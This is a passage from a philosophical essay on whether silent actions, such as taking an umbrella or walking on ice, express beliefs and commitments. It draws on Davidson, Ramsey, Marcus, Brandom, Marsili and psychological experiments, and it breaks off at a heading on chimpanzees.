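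A single act is therefore weak evidence of a belief when the agent might easily have done it for another reason. Several acts together can be much stronger evidence, because an explanation that fits one often fails to fit the next. But another act adds little if the same explanation fits it too. The woman's boots are informative because the errand doesn't explain them. The neighbour would learn little more from a second umbrella, since the woman might have borrowed both from her friend.

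Davidson also holds that an observer needs evidence of a very complex pattern of behaviour to be justified in ascribing even one thought, and that only creatures with a language have such a pattern. The calculation supports his demand for a pattern but not his claim about language, since neither the umbrella nor the boots involves words. Roskies compares behaviour to a rash, which is evidence of Lyme disease even though some people with rashes don't have the disease and some people with the disease have no rash. Reasonable, predictable behaviour can likewise be good evidence of belief without being conclusive.

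### Working back from a walk to lunch

Psychologists have tested whether people interpret one another in roughly this way. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed participants animations in which a triangle represents a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but there are only two spots where they can park, and one may be empty. In one animation, he leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

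Sixteen participants rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. From his silent walk, they judged that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly thought the Mexican truck was probably there, even though that truck never appears in the animation.

The researchers compared such judgements with a computer model of an observer. The model assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs accordingly, and plans an efficient route to what he wants, with a small cost for each step. It allows for some mistakes by assuming that he usually, but not always, chooses the best action. Because it works backwards from what he does to the beliefs and desires behind his plan, this method is called inverse planning. For a single action, the model uses the formula

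Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the student's action, D his desires, P what he sees and S the situation. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he sees P, and B stands for both. The last term on the right is the observer's prior for each combination of initial beliefs, desires and situation. The other terms are the probabilities that the student would see this in that situation, would revise his beliefs in this way, and would then act as he did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the model calculates the product for every combination and scales the results to sum to one. The umbrella calculation works the same way with fewer unknowns.

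Across 73 animations, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with participants' average ratings of desires and at 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. Baker and colleagues also removed parts of the model. When the simulated student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation for beliefs fell to about zero. When walking took no effort, it was 0.10. To judge his beliefs, an observer apparently needs to assume both that the student can be wrong and that he wouldn't walk round a building for no reason.

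These results are weaker evidence about how people reason than they may seem, because a rule based only on which way the triangle moved, without reference to mental states, matched the belief ratings almost as well. Its correlation with them was 0.77, after the researchers had fitted ten weights to the data. It did worse on desires, at 0.62, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. A second experiment separated the two approaches better. Participants watched someone search for a favourite food cart and had to work out where three hidden carts stood. The correlation was 0.91 for the model and 0.61 for the motion rule.

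In the animations, a pattern of behaviour also revealed more than a single act. When the student went straight to the near truck, the model and the participants could infer relatively little about what he thought was behind the building. They could clearly rank his desires and possible beliefs only when he looked at the far spot before choosing a truck.

The correlation of 0.78 measures agreement between a model and a group of observers, not how accurately people can recover someone's beliefs. The student was an animated triangle with no beliefs to recover, and the observers could all have been wrong about a real student. The researchers had also left out five animations in which the student's movements didn't fit the assumption that he was rational. Participants had to choose from a list on which the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, so the belief was made definite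 in advance. The experiment does not address Davidson's question, which in this case would be whether the student was thinking of the Mexican truck as Mexican or as the one with the shortest queue.

Observers can reason similarly from what people leave behind. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger model cases in which nobody sees the behaviour, as when an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry. The detective who follows muddy footprints to the umbrella stand makes the same kind of inference.

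### Bets and degrees of belief

The probability of 0.94 measures how confident the neighbour is that the woman expects rain. It doesn't measure how confident she is that it will rain, and "expects rain" could mean anything from near certainty to a mild suspicion.

Whether someone takes an umbrella depends on her desires as well as her confidence that it will rain. Suppose the umbrella would keep her dry, and getting soaked would be ten times as bad for her as carrying it. Then it is worth taking whenever she thinks the chance of rain is greater than one in ten. If getting soaked would be only twice as bad, it is worth taking only when she thinks rain is more likely than not. Taking the umbrella shows at most that her confidence is above some threshold, and an observer who doesn't know how much she minds getting wet doesn't know what the threshold is.

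This weakens the reply, which says that her act shows a true or false thought. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance of rain and the day stays dry, she hasn't made a mistake. She may also believe that there is a real chance of rain, and that belief is true or false, but one dry day doesn't show that it is false. So an observer who has seen only the umbrella isn't entitled to say she was wrong about the weather. The boots add evidence that she expected rain, because a person is less likely to put up with them all day for a remote possibility.

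The British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure such differences in his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. The traditional method is to offer someone a bet and find the worst odds she will accept. Someone who would pay up to 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains has a degree of belief in rain of 0.8. Ramsey thought ordinary actions resemble bets, in that someone who goes to the station is in effect betting that a train will run.

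One of Ramsey's examples measures degree of belief without a bookmaker. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right but looks out for someone to ask. If he sees a person far off across the fields, how far he will go out of his way to ask depends on how sure he is. Suppose he would lose 60 minutes by being on the wrong road, and the longest detour he would make to ask takes 15 minutes. The time spent on that detour equals the time he expects to lose if he doesn't ask, which is 60 minutes multiplied by his degree of belief that he is on the wrong road. That degree is 15/60, or 0.25, so his degree of belief that he is on the right road is 0.75.

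Ramsey recognised that money bets measure belief inexactly. An extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. He compared the difficulty to that of separating two forces that act together, which is the problem of joint dependence again.

His solution was to begin with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the woman prefers tea to coffee. She can have tea if the coin lands heads and coffee if it lands tails, or the other way round. If she doesn't mind which of these gambles she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. An experimenter can then use the coin to find out how much she values different things. Suppose he finds that cake is worth 10 to her, tea 6 and nothing 0. If she is equally happy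 with tea for certain and with a gamble that gives her cake if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, her degree of belief in rain is 6/10, leaving aside how she feels about the rain itself.

The method separates belief from desire, but only for people whose choices are consistent. Davidson spent several years testing versions of Ramsey's theory on people. In an experiment that Olsson describes, Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith had subjects choose between every pair of items in a small set, and repeated the same choices in later sessions. The items were complex enough that nobody remembered earlier answers, and the subjects received nothing until the end, so they could not learn from the results. At first, some of them chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, which no ranking can explain. After six sessions, they were all close to perfectly consistent. Davidson thought their values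 had been consistent from the start, and their choices had gradually come to reflect those values. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

The experiment was about preferences rather than beliefs. But if someone's choices can change over six sessions without her learning anything new, a measurement of her beliefs based on her early choices may also be wrong.

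Ramsey's gambles also depend on words, unlike the traveller's detour. Someone has to tell the woman that she will get cake if it *rains*, and perhaps how much rain will count and by what time. The description of the gamble determines which proposition her choice is about. Ramsey's method can therefore measure the strength of her belief more precisely than the umbrella can, but it doesn't show that silent behaviour alone could make the content of her belief equally precise.

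### Acting as if it will rain

In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1991), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defined belief in terms of action. She starts from the common view that beliefs explain what people do only in combination with their desires, needs and circumstances. Roughly, she holds that people believe something if, given their wants and situation, they are disposed to act as if a certain state of affairs obtained. A state of affairs is an arrangement of things, properties and relations, such as the cat's being up the oak, and it need not be actual.

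Marcus gives the example of a thirsty man and his dog in a desert. Both see what looks like water in the distance and hurry towards it, but it is a mirage. Although only the man could have said that there was water ahead, both make the same mistake, and it leads them to do the same thing. Marcus thinks it arbitrary to say that only the man believed there was water.

Marcus contrasts her view with R. B. Braithwaite's, which says that a believer must entertain a proposition and be disposed to act as if it were true. She objects that his view rules out unconscious beliefs and the beliefs of creatures without language, because it requires every believer to have something like a sentence in mind. On her account, the dog's belief about the cat relates the dog to the tree itself, so the dog doesn't have to describe the tree.

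Her account seems to make it hard to call the dog's belief false. She says that states of affairs obtain or fail to obtain but are not true or false, and a disposition to bark isn't true or false either. Richard suggests that she can still call a belief true in a derivative sense if a sentence expressing the state of affairs would be true. He compares this to a tree's rings, which are not true or false, although what they indicate about the tree's age is true. Likewise, on this view, the woman's dispositions are not true or false, but they relate her to something that is.

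One objection is that people often act as if something were so without believing it. The woman who wants to spoil the barbecue acts as if it will rain, and so does a cautious woman who thinks it will probably be fine but never goes out without an umbrella. Marcus can answer that neither has the *disposition* to act as if it will rain. The first would leave her umbrella at home if she knew her neighbour was away, and the second would still hang out her washing and lay the table in the garden. Similarly, people who insure their houses against fire don't move their furniture out, so they are acting as if there might be a fire, not as if there will be one.

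This answer works, but it makes the definition less informative. To say what counts as acting as if it will rain, an observer must already know that the woman wants to keep dry, isn't playing a trick, and doesn't think her umbrella is broken. He has to mention other beliefs and desires to define this one. Richard thinks it is a mistake to define belief simply by behavioural dispositions, though he thinks they must be part of the explanation. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, connects a belief with an open-ended cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed, among other things, to conclude that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house. Nobody could list the whole cluster, and a person doesn't need to have consciously connected each disposition with the belief.

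Richard also argues that the state of affairs and the agent's desires do not determine how she will behave. Hesperus, seen in the evening, is the same planet as Phosphorus, seen in the morning. Someone who doesn't know this may get up early to look for Phosphorus after watching Hesperus all evening, and if she denies that they are the same planet, she denies something that could not have been otherwise. Marcus was inclined to say that nobody can really believe an impossibility, and that the person, on learning the facts, would say she had been mistaken in claiming to believe one. Olsson finds it more natural to say that the person believed something false and has now corrected it. The example of the dog on the plank supports Olsson, because the dog acts as if one piece of meat were two, and its behaviour is easy to explain once an observer knows that it sees one and holds the other.

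A person can act in some ways as if something were true and in other ways as if it were false. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) considers visitors to the Skywalk, a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon, who may feel vertigo as they step out. She says they surely believe the glass will hold, since nobody would willingly step onto it otherwise. She introduces the term "alief" for the more automatic state behind such reactions. An observer who saw only a visitor's grip on the handrail might conclude that she thought she was in danger, but would have good reason to reconsider after seeing her beckon her children to join her.

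## What acting commits an agent to, and what speaking adds

A woman walking home looks at a frozen lake and starts to cross it. She says nothing, and nobody is watching. She seems to have committed herself to the ice bearing her weight. According to premise (3) of the objection, she has not, because an act commits its agent to a proposition only if it produces something true or false, and her walk does not.

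"Commit" can mean two things here. An undertaken commitment is a responsibility to others that an agent takes on by a public act. Asserting something, for example, makes her responsible for defending or withdrawing it. A rational commitment is what an agent must accept, do or give up to be consistent with what she already believes and intends. If the woman tells a stranger "The ice is safe", she undertakes a commitment to him. If she walks onto the ice to cross it safely, she is rationally committed to the ice bearing her weight, because she cannot consistently keep to that plan while believing the ice will break.

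The walker can end her commitment by turning back, and she owes nobody an explanation. A speaker who only changes her mind is still committed. If she comes to doubt the ice but doesn't tell the stranger, and he falls in, he can still reproach her.

Premise (3) does not distinguish rational commitments from undertaken ones. It is false of rational commitments, which come from what an agent believes and intends, whether or not she has produced anything true or false. It is more plausible of undertaken commitments, since the stranger has no complaint against a woman who never told him anything. But if the objector restricts the premise to undertaken commitments, he shows at most that the silent walker owes nobody a defence of the claim that the ice will hold.

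Even the restricted premise has exceptions, including some that involve words. Suppose the woman asks the stranger, "Do you know why the ice here is always so safe?" Her question is neither true nor false, but in asking it she takes for granted that the ice is safe, and he can blame her if it isn't. According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, a speaker can become committed to what she presupposes or implies without asserting it. The objector could reply that the proposition still reaches the stranger through her words. But he would then be claiming that commitment requires words, rather than a true or false product, and he would need to give a reason for that claim.

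### What an assertion commits its author to

Many philosophers define assertion by the commitment the speaker takes on. Marsili traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting something to signing a contract or taking an oath.

On Brandom's account in *Asserting* (2019, first published in 1983), people who assert something take on a duty to justify the claim if anyone challenges it, and they license others to use it. Suppose the stranger tells his wife that the ice is safe and she asks how he knows. He can answer that the woman on the shore told him, and his wife should then take her doubts to the woman. If the woman has no good answer, the licence lapses, and the stranger must defend the claim himself or drop it. People treat a claim as in order until someone challenges it. Each justification is a further assertion that someone may challenge, and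 Brandom sets no point in advance at which the challenges have to stop.

Some speakers refuse the duty to justify what they say. A religious enthusiast may cheerfully admit that he cannot justify his claims and go on making them. Brandom still counts these claims as assertions, because the enthusiast is inviting others to take his word for them. But Brandom thinks such cases make sense only if most speakers accept the duty.

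The walker gives no such licence. If the stranger sees her reach the far side, he may tell his wife that the ice is safe and, when she asks how he knows, say that he watched someone cross. That may be excellent evidence, but he cannot refer further questions to the walker as if she had vouched for the ice. If he is heavier than the walker, or is pulling a sledge, he has to work out for himself whether the ice will hold him.

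An assertion also commits its author to what follows from it. If the woman says that the ice is fifteen centimetres thick and that ten is enough for anyone on foot, she has to accept that the ice will hold a person on foot, even if she hasn't drawn that conclusion. This looks more like a requirement of consistency than an obligation to the stranger. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom is wrong to treat commitment and entitlement as analogous to obligation and permission, and doubts that his notion of commitment is normative at all. A separate reason to question the analogy is that people are often committed to claims they were not entitled to make, whereas on the usual view nobody can be obliged to do what she isn't permitted to do.

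The two kinds of commitment remain distinct even here, as lying shows. If the speaker doesn't believe what she said about the thickness of the ice, her own beliefs don't commit her to thinking it will hold anyone. But she must still either defend that consequence to the stranger or take back one of the claims it follows from.

Marsili divides this responsibility into two parts. A speaker is *accountable* for a proposition if others may criticise her if it turns out to be false. She has *discursive responsibility* for it if she must respond to legitimate challenges by either showing that it is true or withdrawing it.

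A speaker can have discursive responsibility, the duty to answer challenges to a claim, without being open to blame if the claim is false, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose someone at a dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." If anyone asks how he knows, he can reply that he is only guessing, so he has no discursive responsibility. But if he knew all along that he had never invited one of them and had asked the other to stay late at the office, the other guests can fairly blame him for spreading a falsehood. In a debating competition, a speaker who has agreed to argue for an absurd thesis must meet every challenge to it, but nobody may blame her for the thesis being false.

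Marsili holds that asserting a proposition involves becoming accountable and discursively responsible for it. The speaker must also utter words with the proposition as their content and present it as true. He does not require words for committing, however. By his definition, a speaker commits to a proposition if she performs "an act" by which she becomes accountable and discursively responsible for it, and this does not rule out a silent act.

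His test for discursive responsibility is whether it makes sense to challenge the truth of the claim. "Is that true?" suits an assertion, but it would be odd to call out to a woman walking over a frozen lake. Marsili distinguishes two reasons why such a challenge might be out of place. It is redundant if someone says "I am uttering a sentence", because the answer is obvious, and illegitimate if someone says "Eat the damn cake!", because the speaker has made no claim to defend. The walker is like the person giving the order, since she has made no claim either. Someone could reasonably ask her "What makes you think it will hold?", but Marsili points out that people can ask this sort of question about guesses and almost any other speech act. So the lone walker has no undertaken commitment, but it is still an open question how much her rational commitment amounts to.

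### Relying on the ice

Walking across a frozen lake is a better test of rational commitment than taking an umbrella. A woman who takes an umbrella to keep dry will stay dry even if it never rains, but a woman who walks across the lake gets across safely only if the ice holds, so the success of her plan depends on the truth of a proposition.

Not everyone who goes out on the ice is committed to the proposition that it will hold. Suppose a child has fallen through, and a man crawls out towards her, thinking there is one chance in three that the ice will give way before he reaches her. If it does, he has not made a mistake about the ice, because he never took it to be sound. Nor is he inconsistent in going. He would be inconsistent if he were certain that the ice could not bear him as far as the child and still meant to reach her over it. He is committed to there being a chance worth taking,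 and he relies on the ice without taking it to be true that it will hold.

The walker means to get across *safely*, and whether this commits her to more depends on a dispute about intention. Grice argued in "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971) that a person intends to do something only if she believes she will do it. On that view the walker must believe that she will get across, and therefore that the ice will hold, while the rescuer strictly speaking intends only to try. Davidson, in "Intending" (1978), describes a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding. If all ten turn out legible, he has made them intentionally. Davidson's example is persuasive, and if it is right, the walker too can intend to cross safely while being unsure of the ice. Consistency then requires only that she not believe the ice will break, which is less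 than believing it will hold.

However, most people who walk across a frozen lake take it for granted that the ice will hold, which is more than merely not disbelieving it. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, explains the difference in "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992). He imagines thinking it equally likely that a chair and a tall ladder are in good order. He sits on the chair without checking it but checks the ladder before climbing, because a mistake about the ladder would be much worse. He is equally confident in both, but when deciding what to do, he takes only the chair's soundness for granted. Bratman calls this *acceptance*, and holds that it can reasonably vary with what is at stake, while belief should not.

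The rescuer doesn't accept, in Bratman's sense, that the ice will hold. He lies flat to spread his weight and has tied a rope to a tree. The walker strides out upright, carrying her shopping, and has done nothing to prepare for falling in. She treats it as settled that the ice will hold, and if it breaks, she was wrong in a way that the rescuer was not. Her conduct as a whole therefore commits her to something close to the truth of the proposition, although merely being on the ice would not.

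Even her commitment is conditional. Consistency requires only that she not combine this plan with the belief that the ice will break. She doesn't have to believe that the ice will hold, because she can drop the plan and go home along the shore. Walking on the ice gives her no evidence about the stretch ahead, and she would be reasoning badly if she concluded that it must be sound because she was already on it.

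The same distinction applies to the woman who takes an umbrella but leaves her washing on the line. If she takes the umbrella because she is counting on rain, and leaves the washing out because she is counting on a dry day, her plans rest on premises that cannot both be true, and she is inconsistent even though she has said nothing. If she thinks rain unlikely and carries the umbrella just in case, she has accepted neither premise, and there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

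### Acknowledging a belief by acting on it

Brandom gives action a larger role in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes belief as a kind of commitment that a person can acknowledge in more than one way. She can assert that the ice will hold, or she can use this as a premise in deciding what to do and act accordingly. On this view, the walker commits herself to its being true that the ice will hold, as a speaker does, but she does not license anyone to repeat a claim.

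Brandom explains thought by way of language, so this is a considerable concession to the reply. The concession is limited, because he holds that only creatures that give and ask for reasons have such commitments, and so a deer that crosses the same lake acknowledges nothing. The objector can therefore keep the idea that language comes first, but has to give up the idea that each act must produce a sentence, or a substitute for one, before it can express a stand on a proposition. The example of the rescuer also calls for a small correction to Brandom. An observer who sees a man on the ice should not conclude that he has acknowledged that the ice will hold, because he may be acting on the premise that it might.

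Some of what people rely on seems too basic to be a premise. In *On Certainty*, notes written shortly before his death in 1951, Wittgenstein remarks that his life shows that he knows, or is certain, that there is a chair over there, for instance when he tells a friend to take it. He also says that he doesn't check that he has two feet before he gets up, and that he has no reason for not checking but simply acts this way.

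Philosophers disagree about whether such certainties have propositions as their content. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, in *Understanding Wittgenstein's On Certainty* (2004), says that they do not. On her reading, this certainty is a kind of trust shown in acting, and the sentence "I have two feet" only describes it from outside. Part of her argument is that for Wittgenstein a proposition is something that could be false, and in ordinary circumstances nothing would count as being mistaken about having feet. Annalisa Coliva, in *Moore and Wittgenstein* (2010), holds that they do, but that these propositions are unusual because they work like rules. They help to determine what counts as evidence for other things, which is why nobody supports them with evidence. The same words can also make an ordinary claim, as when someone says "There is a chair over there" in a room full of smoke, where it would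 be worth checking.

Rational commitment extends further than belief, so an observer cannot assume that someone thinks everything her plan requires. The test for rational commitment seems to favour Coliva. The walker is certain that the lake has a far shore, her plan will fail if it hasn't, and the claim that it has one is true or false. Moyal-Sharrock can answer that this claim states a condition for the plan to succeed, and that the walker doesn't think every such condition, because there are far too many. For example, the lake must not drain away in the next ten minutes, and gravity must go on working. The walker is rationally committed to both, since she would have to reconsider her plan if she came to doubt either, but it is much less clear that her walk expresses a thought about each.

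The soundness of the ice is not one of these doubtful cases, because the woman looked at the ice before stepping onto it and could have decided it was too thin.

### Conduct that creates obligations

The lone walker owes nobody anything because nobody else is involved. When other people are involved, silent conduct can create obligations to them, as contract law has long recognised. In *Brogden v. Metropolitan Railway Company* (1877), a coal supplier signed a draft agreement and returned it to the railway, which never formally accepted it. The railway still ordered coal on the draft's terms, and the supplier delivered it, until they had a dispute. The House of Lords decided that they had a contract because both had behaved as if they did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) likewise allows people to show their assent by acts alone, provided they intend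 the conduct and know, or have reason to know, that the other party may infer assent from it.

The objector can point out that in *Brogden* the terms came from a written document, and the conduct showed only that both sides accepted them.

Psychologists have studied whether people see commitments in much slighter behaviour. In *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter (2018) had children play a game with a puppet. Each player had one marble. The child could roll it down one tube to win a small prize alone, or down another to try for a big prize that took both marbles to knock down. A player who tried for the big prize alone got nothing. A screen partly blocked the puppet's view, so when the big prize appeared, the child could see it but didn't know whether the puppet could.

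The experimenter who worked the puppet then looked at the child, with her own face beside the puppet's. She gave some children a communicative look, with wide eyes and raised eyebrows. With others, she made eye contact with a relaxed, neutral face and then looked past them. The players chose without talking or seeing each other's choice. In the first study, which included 72 five-year-olds, the puppet always went for the small prize. The communicative look led children in that study to expect the puppet to cooperate. In the second study, when their partner did not cooperate, children who had received the communicative look protested as people do when someone has broken a rule.

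The children's protests matter more than their expectations, because a child could expect the puppet to cooperate, as people expect rain, without having any right to complain if it didn't. The experiment also bears on an older dispute about promises. Siposova and colleagues describe conventionalists, such as Searle and John Rawls, as holding that only certain words or conventional acts like nodding can create a promise. T. M. Scanlon instead holds that someone is bound if he intentionally leads another person to expect something of him, knowing that the other wants to be assured of it. The children's protests fit Scanlon's view better, since raised eyebrows are not a conventional way to make a promise.

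The results call for caution, partly because each child had only one test trial. The first study included 72 children, but another 13 did not complete the training, and the researchers excluded 31 more, 13 of whom had broken the rule against telling the experimenter what they were going to do. The look was also not fully independent of language. During the training, the child and the puppet had talked before each trial to decide how to play, so the raised eyebrows may have replaced a sentence the child had already heard several times.

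Acting closely together may suggest commitment even without a signal. In *Observing Joint Action* (2016), John Michael, Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich report four experiments in which people watched videos of two agents acting together, either making separate contributions or coordinating tightly. The viewers judged whether the agents would resist a tempting alternative and stay with the joint task, and for how long. They expected the tightly coordinated agents to be more persistent. But this doesn't show that they thought either agent would wrong the other by leaving. They may have expected the agents to stay because people who work together so smoothly are probably enjoying themselves.

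Most of the commitments in these cases are commitments to *do* something, not to the truth of a claim. The railway had to buy coal, and the puppet was supposed to go for the big prize. Siposova and colleagues gloss the communicative look as "I can see the big prize, let's cooperate". The first half is a claim that could be false and the second half proposes a joint action, but the children complained because the puppet had let them down by not doing its share. So the experiment is good evidence that people can undertake commitments without words, but much weaker evidence that they can commit themselves to the truth of a proposition that way.

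A seller's responsibility for his goods comes closer. Suppose a man at a car boot sale sells a bicycle for fifty pounds without saying a word. Under the British Sale of Goods Act 1979, the contract normally includes a term that he has the right to sell it. If the bicycle turns out to be stolen, the buyer can claim his money back, even if the seller believed the bicycle was his. The seller is therefore accountable, in Marsili's sense, for the truth of something he never said. But the law attaches the term to the sale, and he would be liable even if he had never thought about who owned the bicycle. The case therefore does not support Wollaston by showing that handing over a bicycle has a meaning of its own.

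Open signals need no such rule. Witek (2021), in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts*, builds on Green's view that a person can mean something by openly showing her commitment to it. Someone who isn't angry can't show that she is by putting on a scowl and making sure that others notice. Witek suggests that she instead shows a *commitment* to being angry. An assertion, a guess and a presumption each carry their own kind of commitment, but the scowl isn't marked as any of these. He leaves to future experiments whether sincere scowls also give other people normative expectations.

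The woman on the lake could do something similar. If she stops halfway, stamps on the ice and beckons to the stranger, he can blame her if he follows and falls in. She is accountable for the ice being safe, and not only for something she is supposed to do. If she had said that the ice was safe, she would also have to be able to prove it. Since she only gestured, it is less clear whether she must do so or may answer that she was only showing him that it had held so far. But she has clearly vouched for the ice to some extent, which is enough to make the restricted version of premise (3) false, unless the objector counts her beckoning as something true or false. If he does, he has accepted that people can put forward propositions without words, and his premise excludes only ordinary walking.

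### Saying that the ice is safe and walking round it

Now suppose the woman tells the stranger that the ice is safe and then takes the long path round the lake. Her statement commits her to the ice being safe, though her choice of path makes it seem that she believes it isn't.

Her route does not cancel what she said. To withdraw the claim, she would have to make it clear to the stranger that she was withdrawing it. Setting off along the shore doesn't do that, especially if he has already turned towards the ice. If he falls in, she can hardly defend herself by saying that he should have watched where she went.

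Her words may limit what she does next. Marsili mentions Bart Geurts's suggestion that someone who asserts something should not then act in sharp conflict with accepting it as true. Marsili thinks this is probably right, but he leaves it out of his definition because anyone who is accountable and discursively responsible for a claim will have this obligation anyway. Taking the path is hardly a sharp conflict, since she may like the view. The conflict would be sharper if she sent the stranger across but called her own children back from the edge.

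The restriction is weaker when the agent acts first and speaks afterwards. A woman who has walked across a frozen lake in silence can then say "I wouldn't trust that ice" without going back on anything. Her listener may think she was reckless or that the crossing changed her mind, but he cannot accuse her of having told him otherwise.

What the woman on the path believes is a separate question. She may be lying, or she may be sincere but unable to make herself step onto the ice. The second case fits the notion of alief, which Gendler introduced to explain the vertigo of visitors on a glass walkway. Gendler holds that aliefs respond to habit, unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence. This suggests testing the woman by drilling a hole and showing her thirty centimetres of solid ice. If she then walks across, she probably did doubt the ice before. If she agrees that it would hold a car but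 still keeps to the path, her fear doesn't reliably show what she thinks.

Schwitzgebel is less ready to say that the sincere speaker believes what she says. In "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010), he describes Ben, who has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed but keeps driving towards it out of habit. He also describes Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised when a black student says something clever and expects less of black students from the first day of term. On his dispositional account of belief, her sincere judgements are only some of the dispositions that matter. Juliet's dispositions are so mixed, he says, that it is not quite right to say either that she believes all races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

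Gendler can describe Juliet as having an egalitarian belief and a racist alief. This description works best for brief reactions that the person would disown, like gripping a handrail. But Juliet's expectations affect how she marks essays and whom she calls on in class, so it is harder to deny that they are what she thinks.

The disagreement doesn't change what either woman has committed herself to. The stranger has the same claim on the woman by the lake whether she was lying, frightened or of two minds, although he will blame her more if she was lying. Juliet, too, must defend or withdraw what she said about race if a colleague challenges it, however she behaves in class. A student she has underestimated may have a different complaint, about how she treated him, and she can't answer it by pointing out that she has always *said* the right thing.

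## Who can be answerable for a belief

Malcolm's dog barks up the oak while the cat sits in the maple. The dog is wrong about where the cat is, but nobody would ask it to give reasons. If its owner looked for the cat in the oak, she would be just as wrong, but a passer-by could reasonably ask her why she thought the cat was there.

An agent is answerable to the facts if it can be right or wrong depending on how things are, and answerable to others if they can fairly ask for its reasons. The dog's owner is answerable in both ways, but the dog appears to be answerable only to the facts. If so, an agent can be wrong about something without having to explain it to anyone. Davidson's view rules this out, because he denies that the dog has a belief that could be wrong.

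### The idea of being mistaken

Davidson's doubts about whether anyone can say exactly what the dog believes were not his main reason for denying that it believes anything. His main argument is about error. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it from two of his papers:

(D1) A creature that has any propositional attitude, such as a hope or a fear, has beliefs.

(D2) A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.

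(D3) A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.

(D4) So a creature that has any propositional attitude has a language.

The conclusion is true if the premises are. (D1) is plausible, since a dog could hardly hope that the cat will come down without believing that the cat is up there.

(D2) is more surprising. Davidson thinks that the concept of belief includes the idea that a belief can be false, and that nobody can believe something without understanding that he might be mistaken. In *Rational Animals* he illustrates this with surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. If he is surprised, he not only changes his belief but also notices that the old one was false, and to notice this he must have a belief about his belief.

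(D3) depends on how people acquire the contrast between true and false belief. When two people talk about a tree, each can find that the other describes it differently, and so learn that the tree is a certain way whatever either of them thinks. Davidson calls this triangulation, because the two speakers and the tree form a triangle. He admits he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to acquire the contrast, but he can't see another.

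Roskies finds triangulation unconvincing. She sees no reason why two creatures would have to talk about the tree rather than interact over it in some other way. She also points out that people who compare their views of the tree must already take each other to be part of a world outside their own minds, so triangulation can't be what first gives them the idea of such a world.

Her main objection is that "concept of belief" can mean several things. On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it can tell that someone else has a false belief. Psychologists often test this by hiding something while a child and a puppet watch, moving it when the puppet has gone, and asking the child where the puppet will look. Most of them think children don't pass until they are about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny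 that they believe what they say. So on this reading (D2) is false. Some psychologists think infants recognise other people's false beliefs before they can say much. If they are right, (D3) is false instead.

On an undemanding reading, a creature needs only to grasp that things can be different from how it takes them to be. Davidson's use of surprise suggests that he had something like this in mind, and infants seem to be capable of surprise. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. If Davidson is right that surprise shows a grasp of the concept of belief, infants and monkeys have the concept without language.

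Roskies also considers intermediate readings. On one, a creature must be able to attribute states of mind to others, but need not understand that these can be false. Chimpanzees seem able to do this. Brian Hare and his colleagues found that subordinate chimpanzees take into account whether a dominant one can see the food they are after. A stricter reading requires a creature to think of others as having *beliefs* that explain what they do. Roskies concedes that there is no compelling evidence of this in animals, and that it may well require language. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must think about others' beliefs to have its own.

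She concludes that at least one premise is false on each reading that can be tested against the evidence. She thinks the argument seems convincing because readers can easily take "concept of belief" in an undemanding sense in (D2) and a demanding sense in (D3). Both premises may then be true, but the argument is invalid.

A defender of Davidson should question the evidence about infants. If an infant looks longer at one toy, that shows it expected two, but not that it thinks its expectation was false. A supermarket self-checkout compares the weight in its records with the weight on its scale and stops the sale if they differ, but nobody thinks it has the idea of being mistaken. The man with the coin has a thought about his own belief, and looking time alone can't show whether an infant has such a thought or has only detected a mismatch.

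This defence makes (D3) more plausible but (D2) less so. The more it takes to have the idea of being mistaken, the less reason there is to think that every believer has it. People hold many beliefs without ever thinking about them, and Roskies argues that a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. It also seems a creature can be wrong without knowing what being wrong is, just as it can be ill without knowing what illness is.

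Davidson could answer that illness is a poor comparison. A vet can find an infection in the dog, but perhaps nothing in the dog makes its barking a *mistake*, and observers only call it one because the description is convenient, as they might with a heat-seeking missile. This answer would be less plausible if there were evidence that an animal treats its own choices as open to correction and corrects them when it gets better information.

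### Chimpanzees and misleading clues

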